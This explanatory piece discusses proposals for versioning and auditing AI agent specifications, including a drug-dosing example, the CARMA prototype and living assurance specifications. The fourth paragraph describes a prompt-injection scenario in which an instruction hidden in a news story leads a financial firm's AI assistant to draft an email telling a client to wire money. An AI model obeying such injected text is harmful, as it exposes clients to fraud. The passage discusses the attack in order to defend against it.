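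Kumar and Jha (2026) report in *The Missing Layer* that teams deploying AI agents tend to be less careful. They say an agent's specification is typically a system prompt, the standing instructions for a language model, which individual engineers edit without review or version control. They have not yet published a structured survey to support this. In July 2026 they proposed that every specification should have numbered versions, an owner and a procedure for changes, and that the software should log the version and clause behind each decision to block or allow an action.

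One of their examples is a specification for a program that advises doctors on drug doses. A clinical safety committee owns the specification, and the medical director and the head of information security must approve each new version. Suppose the program suggests penicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy. The software blocks the suggestion and logs that it violated the contraindications clause in version 3 of the specification. A reviewer can then look up the clause and find out who approved it. If an engineer had since edited version 3 without renumbering it, the reviewer would be reading a rule that was not in force when the suggestion was blocked.

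The log helps less when no clause forbade the harm. If the program recommends ten times the right dose and cites an approved source, as the rules require, the log shows only that version 3 allowed it. The committee at least knows which document to amend. Kumar and Jha don't claim that their scheme would prevent mistakes in specifications.

They seem too optimistic about how easy some rules are to write. In their main scenario, an attacker hides an instruction in a news story, and a financial firm's AI assistant drafts an email telling a client to wire money. Their remedy is a rule that text from the news service may not produce "action-recommending content", which they call a two-line invariant. But somebody has to define a recommendation, and "analysts expect the shares to fall" might well count as one. In practice, a language model would probably have to decide what counts.

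All this is still a proposal. Their prototype, CARMA, is for agents that load data into company databases, with rules such as "each customer has exactly one current record". They report having built the rule language, the versioned store and the log that links decisions to versions. They are still working on detecting conflicts between rules and on enforcing the rules against a hostile agent. They have not validated any of it, and expect to release a first version with test results within a year.

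In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues proposed something broader, a "living assurance specification". A rule that engineers took from a traffic regulation would stay linked to the tests that exercise it, the proofs that depend on it and the monitors that enforce it. If the regulator changed the rule, engineers could list everything they had to redo. They describe this as a long-term objective, and so far only separate pieces exist. One of these, TARGET, converts written traffic rules into a structured form and then into simulated driving tests. A link from a clause in the specification to a regulation records where the clause came from, but not whether the two have the same meaning, so somebody would have to compare them again after every change to either.
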